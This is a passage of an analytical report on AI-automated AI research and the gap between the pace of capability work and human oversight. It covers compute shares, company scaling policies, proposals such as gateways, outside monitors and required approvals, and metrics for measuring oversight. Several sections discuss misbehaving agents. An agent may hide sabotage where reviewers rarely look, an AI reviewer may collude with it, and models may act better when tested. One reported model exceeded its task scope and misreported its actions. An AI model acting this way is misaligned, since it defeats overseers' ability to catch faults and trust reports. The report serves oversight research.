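If d is 3 and a is 2, the gap widens by one unit a year. Doubling both speeds makes it widen by two units a year. Safety research would have to speed up more than 1.5 times as much as capability research for the gap to narrow. Equal speed-ups narrow the gap only if oversight was already catching up. The formula also assumes that companies adopt new tools as fast as researchers produce them.

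There is some reason to expect s to be smaller than c. Suppose agents make part of each kind of research eight times faster, while people do the rest at their old speed. If that part is 80% of capability research and 50% of safety research (both invented figures), then by Amdahl's law capability research becomes about 3.3 times faster and safety research only about 1.8 times faster. But Carlsmith points out that problems with checking AI work slow down capability research too, so companies have a strong commercial reason to solve some of them.

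Even if safety research keeps up, people need time to act on it. Outside auditors have to try a new tool, staff have to learn to use it, and a government may have to write rules for it. Chan and colleagues warn that these processes may not speed up along with AI. Suppose a dangerous capability is six years of research away at today's speed, and the tool for overseeing it needs four years of research and then one year of human preparation that nobody can shorten.

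| Speed-up of capability research | Capability arrives after | Tool in use after, with the same speed-up | Safety speed-up needed to be on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 years | 5 years | 0.8× |
| 2× | 3 years | 3 years | 2× |
| 4× | 1.5 years | 2 years | 8× |
| 6× | 1 year | 1.7 years | No speed-up is enough |

Without automation, the tool in this example would be ready for use a year before the capability arrives. If automation makes both safety and capabilities research four times faster, it would be ready six months after. Once the capability is less than a year away, even instant safety research would be too late, because institutions need a year to prepare. They could shorten the delay by starting to prepare before the tool is finished. Chan and colleagues also note that fast progress might prompt governments to act sooner, and that better AI forecasting could help them decide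 what to do.

METR has estimated how much faster Anthropic's capabilities are improving, but its assessment gives no such figure for safety research. The available evidence is discouraging. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that in September, while METR was still working on its assessment, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei urged AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. There may also be less time than a steady doubling of speed suggests. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

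### The safety share of computing power

Whether the tools arrive in time also depends on what share of their resources companies give to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the most specific figure available, which is that safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026.

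This percentage covers one week of research computing and does not count staff or money. The share of all the company's computing would be smaller. According to IT之家, Anthropic adds that safety research usually needs much less computing than training a frontier model, so the figure does not measure its total effort on safety. The April experiment supports this point, since the whole project cost less than a few weeks of a researcher's time at the $150 an hour Anthropic paid in August.

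Automation weakens that defence. When people do the research, a company can expand its safety work by hiring more of them, without using much more computing power. AI agents need computing power to run as well as to carry out experiments, so the share of computing used for safety becomes a better guide to the share of research devoted to it. Safety research may also need more computing power if the important faults appear only in large models that work for days at a time.

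It is hard to say exactly what should count as safety research, because some work, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably, makes the model both safer and more useful. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) recommends counting doubtful cases as capability research, since a company under a limit on that research would have a reason to relabel it as safety. By this rule, a company's safety share might be smaller than its own estimate. But outsiders could at least check the company's total computing, which Anthropic considers one of the easiest inputs to verify, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

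A company can get more computing power for safety research by taking it from customers or from capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares these options in an economic model. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety research more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. These numbers depend on assumptions about how much risk each unit of safety research removes, which nobody knows how to measure, so they are better evidence that early investment helps than of how much it helps.

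In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose moving computing away from capability research. In their example, capability research falls from 64% of a company's computing to 19%, while other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%. They estimate that a 15% cap on computing for capabilities from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year. They doubt a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to agree on something more lasting.

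Another approach is to make capability research wait for oversight, so that oversight tools arrive before people need them. In November 2026 Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that companies adopt common limits on their models and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a certain milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's figures for one possible measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins.

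Kaplan acknowledges that pretraining loss would be an incomplete measure, because it does not reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. GPT-6 Astra's greater control over its own reasoning came from that later stage, so a limit on loss alone would not have caught it. The milestones for understanding and monitoring would be even harder to measure, because a model that hides its faults can make a company's monitoring look better than it is.

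## Oversight that is possible but not carried out

A company can have better oversight tools every year and still carry out a smaller share of the oversight it could, for example because nobody investigates the training runs its monitors flag.

### Why a company might check less than it could

The company bears the cost of checking a model, including the cost of a delayed release, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thorough review of a new model would cost a company $100 million, mostly in delayed sales. The review would lower the chance of a $10 billion accident from 3% to 1%, preventing $200 million of expected harm, so society would gain from it. But if the company would pay for only a quarter of the damage, the review would save it $50 million, and the company would make more money by skipping it.

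Competition gives AI companies a reason to skip checks that they could carry out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reviewed the prospectus Anthropic published before it sold shares to the public. On his reading, the core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Managers who believe that will worry that a competitor could get ahead during each week of review. They may skip checks even if they care about safety, because they expect that a less careful rival would do more harm if it took the lead.

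Past success also makes checking look unnecessary. If reviewers examine 1,000 randomly chosen outputs and find nothing wrong, a manager may reasonably ask why they should continue. Provided the reviewers would have noticed every fault, the manager can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of the outputs are faulty. But this is evidence about the model that produced those outputs, which the lab will soon replace. AISI's outdated judgement about internet access was a mistake of this kind.

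### Fewer people with a say

AI research still depends on the cooperation of many people. An engineer who thinks a project is dangerous can refuse to work on it, warn colleagues or resign. AI agents weaken this check if they do the work regardless of what the staff think. Suppose each researcher on a dangerous project has a 10% chance of objecting, independently of the others. At least one of 100 researchers will almost certainly object, but there is a 59% chance that none of five will. Real colleagues influence one another, so the difference may be smaller, but a smaller team still has fewer people who might resist a bad decision.

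Oversight inside the company could still improve. A chief executive, for example, could learn more from a daily summary of the agents' work than from the managers of a large department. But society would have 95 fewer people inside the company who could object or tell someone outside.

Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, argues that the public does not know how far the leading companies intend to automate AI development. She writes that they plan for AI to do most of the work, with people left to read reports and check that the agents are still on task. She cites OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models internally rose 100-fold in six months. Piper thinks faster automation necessarily means less human oversight, which is too strong if monitors can help a few people oversee more. Her point about the public holds either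 way, because people cannot object to plans they have never heard of.

Outsiders also tend to see models late. Brinsa notes that one of the most useful facts METR obtained from Anthropic was the date each model became available to most of its staff. A model can help build its successor for months while the public is still discussing the previous generation, and some models are never released.

Ownership can leave decisions to even fewer people. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. Together with the employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to hold the company to its public mission.

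Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and one designated officer decide whether an assessment of catastrophic risk is adequate and whether development should go ahead. The board and the trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. Their explicit approval is needed only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the risk.

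Anthropic offsets this by promising to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees and to let staff report breaches anonymously. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. These protections are useful, but they rely on a large staff who understand what they read, so they will protect less if automation reduces the number of staff or how well they understand the research.

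### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

The policy is voluntary, and it includes a threshold for automated research. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It will also consider it met if there is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without a significant contribution from AI. The pace must also be double the fastest that the company sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much.
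- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- Progress seems likely to accelerate even more if the trend continues.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' normal progress in one. Because improvements multiply, this squares the annual gain. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing and methods that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold effective gain. At double the rate, the gain would be 81-fold (9²).

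Doubling progress takes much more than doubling what researchers get done. Cotra reasons that, since growth in computing supplies part of the progress, research methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally,

speedup in methods = √(speedup in labour),

so labour would have to speed up four to nine times. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten, because good ideas get harder to find, and stresses that the figure is very uncertain. If it is roughly right, the threshold comes late as a warning about oversight. By the time progress has doubled, each researcher may already be responsible for about ten times as much work.

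Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. It would keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that departs from its published principles. It also plans to do ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically, and report on all of this to at least one outside reviewer. If the public version of a report leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk, Anthropic must get a full external review. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve the choice.

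These plans could considerably increase the oversight achieved, but none requires the company to slow down or stop. Anthropic puts its most demanding standards in a separate list of recommendations for the whole industry, and says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One is that a developer should make a strong argument that its models have no dangerous goals, allowing for the possibility that AI has manipulated the evidence. Another, which directly addresses the concentration of power, is that even malicious insiders with full access, including the chief executive, should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe.

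Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. An earlier version of its policy committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The new version describes competitive pressure more openly and binds the company less.

The reporting timetable could also become a problem. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If progress were twice as fast, six months would bring as much change as a year normally does. The policy does require an extra analysis within 30 days if Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, but this depends on the company noticing the greater risk.

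### Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold

The evidence for these decisions has sometimes been thin. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of its autonomy tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company therefore based its decision that month mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Outside review had some effect, and in May METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report along the lines the two had discussed.

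In August, Anthropic again concluded that it had not met the threshold, but SiliconANGLE reported that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before. In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed that threshold by then.

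The day after METR published, Cotra went further and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She based this on her reading of the policy and of METR's wider assessment, which put the company's current pace at about double. She works at METR but was speaking for herself, and she had not seen the unredacted assessment. Her conclusion is compatible with METR's review, because the review looked back to July, while she was describing November.

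In the first version of its prospectus, on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for significant acceleration. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* that Anthropic also said in the November version that it had no plans to let Claude design and build future frontier models without substantial human oversight and understanding, and that it was considering changing its policy to preserve human control.

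On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner points out that this doesn't contradict the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published a day earlier, in which the company judged that this model had not met the threshold.

It makes sense to act on expectations, because faster progress shows up in test results only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders can't check forecasts they haven't seen, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its redactions also kept METR from publishing the forecasts METR had seen. The company was still "evaluating the implications" of its decision. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed July's version of the policy as current,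 so it had not yet adopted a change to preserve human control.

Outside review also depends on the company's consent. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact any of METR's review of another part of the August report. Anthropic did neither. METR had much more access for its later assessment of acceleration, but Brinsa notes that Anthropic could still decline individual requests, and that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

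### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

A company's own check can also stop the release of something valuable. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within the authorised scope of a task and the other on reporting the actions it had taken. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Greater independence and less reliable reports would have made oversight both more necessary and more difficult,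 so the tests found a serious problem.

Holding the model back was probably easier because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so customers already had a strong model to use. Comparing the new model with its predecessor also gave managers a fairly clear result. The decision would have been harder if a rival had just taken the lead.

A decision about release also doesn't settle how a company uses a model internally, which matters more for automated research. A model that customers never see could still write training code. However, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) mentions that OpenAI had recently paused development of other models over similar concerns, so its checks don't apply only to the final release.

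Jackson supports the decision but objects that a private company made it alone. OpenAI chose the tests, set the passing standard and judged the result, and it could lower that standard next time. The case is good evidence that a company can act on its own oversight even when this puts it at some disadvantage, but much weaker evidence that competing companies will keep doing so.

### Requiring human approval

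In 2024, an international group of scientists proposed a red line: no AI system should be able to improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), which came out of a workshop that year, points out that it is unclear what would count as meaningful approval.

People chose the tasks for AIDE², the system that rewrote an AI research agent's code, and started the run. Over the next eight days it adopted seven of its own rewrites. If permission to start the run counts as approval, the red line would forbid very little, because companies always authorise their agents at some point. If each rewrite needs approval, a person could easily have made the seven decisions for AIDE², but the fictional lab from earlier would have to approve 8,000 changes a week.

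Approving each new model would be a compromise. But if that lab trained a new model every 12 weeks, each approval would cover the effects of 96,000 changes. The person approving the model would probably depend on summaries and test results that AI had produced.

The person approving also has to understand what they are approving and have a real chance to refuse, or approval becomes as routine as it is for permission requests in Claude Code. The rule would therefore need to specify what they must know and how long they have to decide, and protect their career if they refuse.

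The workshop's paper avoids defining approval and sets minimum standards instead. They apply once agents significantly automate AI development or significantly accelerate it. Developers should then:

- understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems and establish that they are safe, even when AI carries out this work;
- be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs;
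- quickly tell their own government about potentially catastrophic risks from new capabilities that automated research has produced;
- prevent people or AI systems from stealing critical AI software, if rapid autonomous improvement becomes possible.

Separate thresholds for automation and acceleration are sensible. A company could automate most of its research without speeding it up much, perhaps because it lacked computing power, and its staff could still lose their understanding of the work. Anthropic's threshold would not cover this case unless its models could replace the entire research staff.

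The main weakness is that "significantly" and "understand" are open to interpretation, and a company in a race has an incentive to interpret them generously. Comprehension audits could test the first standard, but someone outside the company would need the power to require them and to act if the staff failed.

### Risk tiers, outside monitors and sign-off

In December 2026, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a more detailed structure. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) is its designers' summary. An AI system doing research would work in a sealed environment and could act on the outside world only through a single gateway. The gateway would be ordinary software, so the AI system could not persuade it with an argument. It would permit only actions on an approved list, record each one and be able to stop any action immediately.

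Before each project, researchers would sort the expected actions by risk. Routine work could go ahead at full speed. People would have to approve a written case for anything harder to reverse, such as a change to the training process or the tests the next model must pass.

A monitor from the same company as the research system would check every action. This monitor might share the system's blind spots or collude with it, so a second monitor from a different company would have to approve all non-routine actions and check a sample of the rest. The second monitor would report to an independent panel, and the panel to a government body, without going through the company's board.

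Any monitor could freeze the work immediately, but only a person on the outside panel could restart it. Creating or deploying a successor model would always require human approval. Ginns and colleagues tested the design on paper against five imagined incidents, based on behaviour AI systems had shown in experiments. In three of them, the design would have stopped the harmful action before it took effect.

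These safeguards would address several reasons companies don't carry out oversight. Managers could not switch off the outside monitor to meet a deadline, and a small group inside the company could not restart a frozen project on its own. The permanent record, with a copy held elsewhere, would let outsiders check the company's account of what happened.

The risk tiers are harder to get right, because even a routine task can lead to dangerous actions. The gateway would help by refusing actions that nobody had approved in advance, but research often requires unplanned steps. Approving more actions in advance would reduce delays but increase the risk of allowing a dangerous one.

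False alarms could also overwhelm the panel. At the blocking rate in the earlier example with 30,000 agents, the panel would have to review about 6,400 freezes a week, or 38 an hour, day and night. It would need either a large expert staff or monitors that raise far fewer false alarms. If it approved restarts without investigating them, it would no longer provide a real outside check.

Companies may also refuse to let a competitor's model inspect their most valuable research. Ginns and colleagues concede that the design assumes companies will allow this or the law will compel them to. Human approval of each successor is a safeguard only if the person can tell a safe model from an unsafe one, which is the hardest judgement in the process.

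### Slowing or pausing

A slowdown would directly reduce the need for oversight, because people would have fewer changes to check and more time between models. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic argued in June for keeping open the option to slow or pause frontier development. Several AI leaders joined a call for a slower pace in September. That month, ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying the decision to go further should depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices.

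Not all the companies agree. Elon Musk said in March that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" as xAI improved its models. Scientific American points out that a slowdown would require rival companies and several governments to accept the same limits at the same time, and that no treaty obliges them to. Ginns and colleagues see no sign of such an agreement, so they prefer to plan for automated research. But their structure has a similar weakness, since a company in a country that did not adopt it could move faster.

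The argument against one company pausing by itself is strongest when a careful company is only slightly ahead of a careless one. But if every company uses this argument, each can point to the others and none slows down. Anthropic tries to avoid this with conditional commitments, which apply when it is confident that its relevant competitors are taking similar precautions. This could work if companies could verify one another's conduct. Otherwise, two companies that would both prefer to slow down might each wait for the other.

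A pause also doesn't oblige anyone to use the extra time well. Researchers could spend six months building better monitors and studying their current models, or they could spend them preparing a larger training run for when the pause ends. A pause would therefore do more for oversight if companies had to meet a standard, such as passing an audit, before resuming.

### Laws on AI used inside companies

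*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* reported that, as of April 2025, the American and British AI safety institutes could not assess models that companies used only internally. Some laws now cover internal use.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 and explicitly covers developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so officials can learn about an unreleased model while the public cannot. The law mainly requires companies to describe and report what they do, and it does not set a minimum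 amount of human review.

The European Union's AI Act applies mainly once a company puts a model on the market. It excludes research, testing and development before that point, except for tests in real-world conditions. A company that already sells one of the most capable models must assess and reduce the serious risks from that model, including risks from its development. It is less clear how far this duty extends to a stronger model that the company keeps for its own research.

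Neither law requires a company to get permission before it uses one model to build the next. Officials may learn what the company considers risky, and can penalise it for breaking rules. But before it releases a model, the company largely decides how much of its automated research a person has to understand.

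## Evidence that would tell a widening gap from a narrowing one

To find out whether its oversight gap is growing, a company needs figures it can compare from one generation of models to the next. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking AI research automation and its effects, grouped by how a company would collect them:

- **Experiments:** AI performance on research tasks; how AI working alone compares with people and with mixed teams; how often oversight systems catch deliberate sabotage; how models behave in tests for misalignment; and how fast the computing needed for a given level of performance falls.
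- **Surveys:** how much staff think AI speeds up their work, and how far AI is involved in high-stakes decisions.
- **Operations:** how researchers spend their time; how many AI outputs have defects, sorted by how much review they received; and incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert the research.
- **Organisation:** the number of researchers and the spread in their performance; how the company divides its computing power; computing's share of research spending; and what AI systems may do with and without human approval.

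Many of these metrics track how much of the research AI does or how fast AI improves. If computing takes up a growing share of research spending, for instance, agents may be replacing staff, or the company may be buying chips for a larger training run. Neither explanation shows how well anyone checks the work. Six of the metrics relate more directly to that.

### Six metrics that bear on oversight

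A company can test its oversight system by telling a model to sabotage an experiment, plant a security hole or falsify an evaluation, then counting how often it gets caught. The model works in a sealed copy of the company's research environment. The test measures oversight capacity, but not how often agents would attempt sabotage unprompted or whether staff act on warnings in an ordinary week. METR found that detection depends partly on how strong the monitor is relative to the agent, so a company would have to repeat the test with each new model.

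Chan and colleagues suggest a short survey each time staff sign off on a high-stakes decision, such as whether to scale up a training run, how to divide computing power between teams or when to release a model. The survey would ask whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or drafted the memo, whether people adopted its recommendation largely unchanged, and how they oversaw the AI. Staff may play down AI's role to protect their reputations. Companies will also want to keep the answers confidential because they reveal strategy.

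An AI system could track how researchers spend their time by classifying their on-screen activity, such as writing code, designing an experiment or reviewing an agent's output. It would miss thinking done away from the screen, such as on the way home, and it couldn't distinguish a reviewer who is concentrating from one who is just scrolling. Staff may also object to the surveillance.

For the defect metric, a company would randomly sample its AI outputs, such as code changes, analyses of experiments and logs of how an agent monitored a training run. It would record what kind of human review each output received, how much AI helped the reviewer, how serious any defects were, and whether they came to light during review, after review or once the output was in use. Defects in code are fairly easy to define, but experts can disagree about whether an analysis is wrong, and the disagreement may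 surface only years later.

A record of subversion incidents would include failed attempts as well as successful ones. Each entry would describe what the system tried to do, on which task and with how much autonomy, how the company found out, and how much damage the attempt could have caused. It would also assess whether the system was pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. This can be hard to tell because a model's account of its own reasoning is sometimes misleading.

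A permission list is the easiest of the six to compile, because a company already has to decide whether agents may change production code, start training runs or reach sensitive data. But the list describes policy, and practice may be looser. Managers may grant exceptions freely, and approvers may approve requests without reviewing them.

Chan and colleagues recommend that companies start by measuring high-stakes decisions, researchers' time and permission lists, which they consider the most feasible metrics. Defects would take the most effort to measure. That order is practical, but it leaves the only metric that directly tracks the oversight gap until last. A company could follow the advice for a year and learn a great deal about its procedures without knowing whether more faulty work was getting through.

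| Metric | If the gap is widening | If the gap is narrowing | What fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of oversight systems | New agents evade detection more often | Detection holds up or improves against the newest agents | Detection of old, familiar attacks improves |
| High-stakes decisions | People adopt AI recommendations they cannot explain | AI analysis helps people find risks and change their plans | AI plays a larger role |
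| Researchers' time | Less review of consequential work, and more serious defects escape | Review shifts to consequential work, and fewer serious defects escape | Total hours of review fall |
| Defects by level of review | More serious defects escape, and people take longer to find them | Fewer serious defects escape, and people find them sooner | Reviewers record more defects, or fewer |
| Subversion incidents | Attempts become more common while detection stays the same | Attempts become rarer while detection stays the same or improves | The number of recorded incidents rises |
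| Permission lists | Agents gain important permissions without evidence that they are reliable | Agents gain permissions only after passing relevant tests | The list of permitted actions grows |

The figures in the last column are the easiest to collect. To tell a widening gap from a narrowing one, a company nearly always needs a second measurement, usually of how much its oversight misses.

### How the figures can mislead

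The number of incidents a company records depends on how many happened and what share it noticed. If it records 20 in spring and 40 in autumn, its agents may have misbehaved twice as often, or better monitors may have noticed twice the share. A count of zero is also ambiguous, because a company that never looked would record zero too. If governments or journalists treat a high count as a disgrace, companies will have a reason to look less carefully.

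Rates are more useful than counts because they account for growth in the amount of work. For example, AISI reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and another tester could compare that rate with its own on the same challenge. But the comparison would be fair only if both had searched their records equally thoroughly.

Review hours are similarly ambiguous. If reviewers used to spend 500 hours a week on agents' code and now spend 300, they may have a tool that directs them to the risky lines, or they may have stopped reading some of the code. Even a rise could be a sign of weaker oversight, if the code had become so hard to follow that reviewers spent longer on it and understood less.

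Staff may correct an AI less often because its work has improved or because they have stopped noticing faults. Anthropic reports that for a year its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often, even on the most open-ended tasks, and it treats this as evidence that the code works. Inattention could also raise the company's reported success rates, because the Claude model that judges sessions counts one as successful only if the agent clearly did the job without needing correction. Inattention is unlikely to explain most of the increase, since success on open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months and the models also improved greatly on tests with fixed checks. But it could easily explain a change of a few points, and a company would have only small changes to interpret once its agents succeeded most of the time.

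Defect rates sorted by level of review are also hard to interpret. Suppose a lab closely examines its 100 riskiest changes and finds defects in ten, then skims 900 routine changes and finds defects in nine. The closely reviewed changes appear ten times as likely to have defects. Part of the difference arises because those changes were riskier, and part because closer review catches more defects. The lab can't separate these effects unless it chooses at random which changes get the closer review.

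In a test, the company knows exactly what it planted, but the test may not resemble real work. Research projects last longer and involve more people than most tests can reproduce, and models may behave better when they recognise a test.

Most of the organisational and operational metrics also lag behind events. A defect may take months to surface, and by then the agents that produced it may have helped train the next model. Chan and colleagues warn that once the metrics look worrying, there may be much less time to respond.

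### Estimating what reviewers miss

A company can get the second measurement it needs by planting defects, much as it would test a monitor with artificial harmful actions. Someone adds known defects to copies of real outputs, sends the copies through ordinary review with everything else, and removes them before anyone uses the work.

In an invented example, a lab plants 100 defects. Its reviewers find 70 of these and also 35 real ones. If real defects are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers caught 70% of the real ones too, so

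real defects ≈ 35 / 0.70 = 50.

Reviewers therefore missed about 15 real defects. Chance affects both counts, so the true total could plausibly be between about 40 and 60, but even a rough estimate is better than knowing only that reviewers found 35.

The estimate can distinguish between cases that look identical in the raw figures. Suppose that by autumn, reviewers of the same number of outputs find 48 real defects instead of 35. The lab can interpret the increase only if it also knows how many planted defects they found:

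| | Spring | Autumn, if review got worse | Autumn, if review got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found, out of 100 | 70 | 40 | 96 |
| Real defects found | 35 | 48 | 48 |
| Estimated real defects | 50 | 120 | 50 |
| Estimated real defects missed | 15 | 72 | 2 |

If reviewers find only 40 of the planted defects, the agents have become more error-prone and the reviewers less effective, so nearly five times as many defects escape review. If they find 96, the agents are no more error-prone than before and almost no defects escape. Planted defects also help interpret changes in hours of review. A fall from 500 hours to 300 suggests efficiency if reviewers still find 70% of the planted defects, and neglect if they find 40%.

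All this depends on how closely the planted defects resemble real ones. If reviewers were half as likely to catch a real defect as a planted one, they would have caught only 35% of the real ones in spring, and 65 out of about 100 would have escaped, not 15. People who invent defects tend to think of obvious mistakes, such as a reversed sign. It is better to plant defects modeled on ones that passed the lab's own review and were discovered later. These are probably harder to find than average, so the lab would tend to overestimate how much it misses, which is safer than underestimating it.

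Deliberate subversion breaks the assumption altogether. An agent that wants to hide a flaw can study how people review its work and put the flaw where they are least likely to look, whereas honest mistakes aren't placed to avoid review. Suppose the agent hides five security holes, and reviewers have a 5% chance of noticing each. There is a 77% chance that they notice none. In that case, the lab would estimate the number of hidden holes as 0 / 0.70 = 0, and it would get the same answer if there were fifty and reviewers missed them all.

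An AI reviewer that colludes with the agent could make the estimate less accurate by reporting every planted defect but not the real sabotage. The estimate is more cautious if skilled people or a strong model design the flaws to evade review, but it is still valid only if they are at least as good at hiding flaws as the agent is. A company can therefore measure how well it catches mistakes much more reliably than how well it catches deliberate sabotage.

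### The most informative study a company could run now

A company could learn most by having independent experts review a random sample of the AI work it has already accepted, far more thoroughly than the first time. They would repeat this for each new generation of models. This would measure what ordinary oversight misses, whatever combination of people, monitors and tests it uses.

The sample should come from records that agents don't write, such as the version-control system and the cluster's own logs. The company would sort outputs by how much damage a mistake could do, then draw heavily from the consequential ones, so that thousands of chart labels did not crowd out a few changes to the training data. It would draw the sample only after ordinary review had finished, because reviewers who knew a piece of work was in the study might take special care over it.

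The outside experts would not know who had approved each output or what that person had thought of it. They would read the code, rerun analyses and repeat small experiments, then judge each output sound, defective or impossible to assess in the time available. The last verdict matters because the gap can widen as people understand less of the work, before anyone can point to a defect. An increase in that verdict from 5% of one model's work to 25% of the next model's would be a warning, even if the experts found fewer defects.

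Deep review will miss things too. To estimate how many, two experts can examine some of the same outputs separately. If one finds 24 defects, the other finds 20 and 16 are common to both, then

total defects ≈ 24 × 20 / 16 = 30.

Together the two experts found 28 defects, so about two remain. As with paired monitors, shared blind spots make this estimate too low, because it leaves out defects that neither expert could have recognised. Using experts with different backgrounds reduces the problem somewhat.

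Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. In each round, new experts should re-examine some first-round outputs without knowing which they are. If they find many more defects than the first experts did, reviewers have become stricter or better, and the company can adjust for that before attributing any increase in defects to the new model. The company should also give a random sample of outputs a second ordinary review before use. If fewer defects get past review in this sample, more human review would still improve the work. If the number hardly changes, the company can use the deep review to tell whether there were few defects to find or ordinary reviewers can't find them.

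The required sample size depends on how common serious defects are. By the standard formula for comparing two rates, a company needs about 200 outputs from each generation for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% defective to 20%. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% requires about 430 from each, and detecting a rise from 1% to 2% requires about 2,300. At four hours per output, the smallest of these studies takes 800 hours per generation, or about five weeks for four experts. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid safety researchers in August, that would cost $120,000, a trivial amount for a leading AI company. The largest would take more than 9,000 hours per generation. The study is therefore practical for measuring fairly common defects in consequential work, but it would measure rare disasters poorly.

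The company should report the total number of escaped defects as well as the rate, since growing output can raise the total even as the rate falls.

The company's own staff would be poorly placed to run the study because they would be grading their own oversight. In September, Anthropic announced a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to its internal risk assessment teams'. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor the figures the company publishes. With that access, they could draw the sample themselves, so the company could not steer them towards its best work.

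Experts could not assess some parts of AI research in four hours. For example, a bad choice of research direction may look reasonable for a year. An agent skilled enough to fool the original reviewers on purpose might also fool the experts, although the experts would have more time and the agent could not know in advance which of its outputs they would examine.

### What companies publish

Public information covers automation much better than oversight. Companies regularly report test scores, the share of code that AI writes, how long agents run and how often they finish a task. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published how their models' pretraining loss has changed over time, with OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5, according to Kaplan. Pretraining loss doesn't measure whether staff are keeping up.

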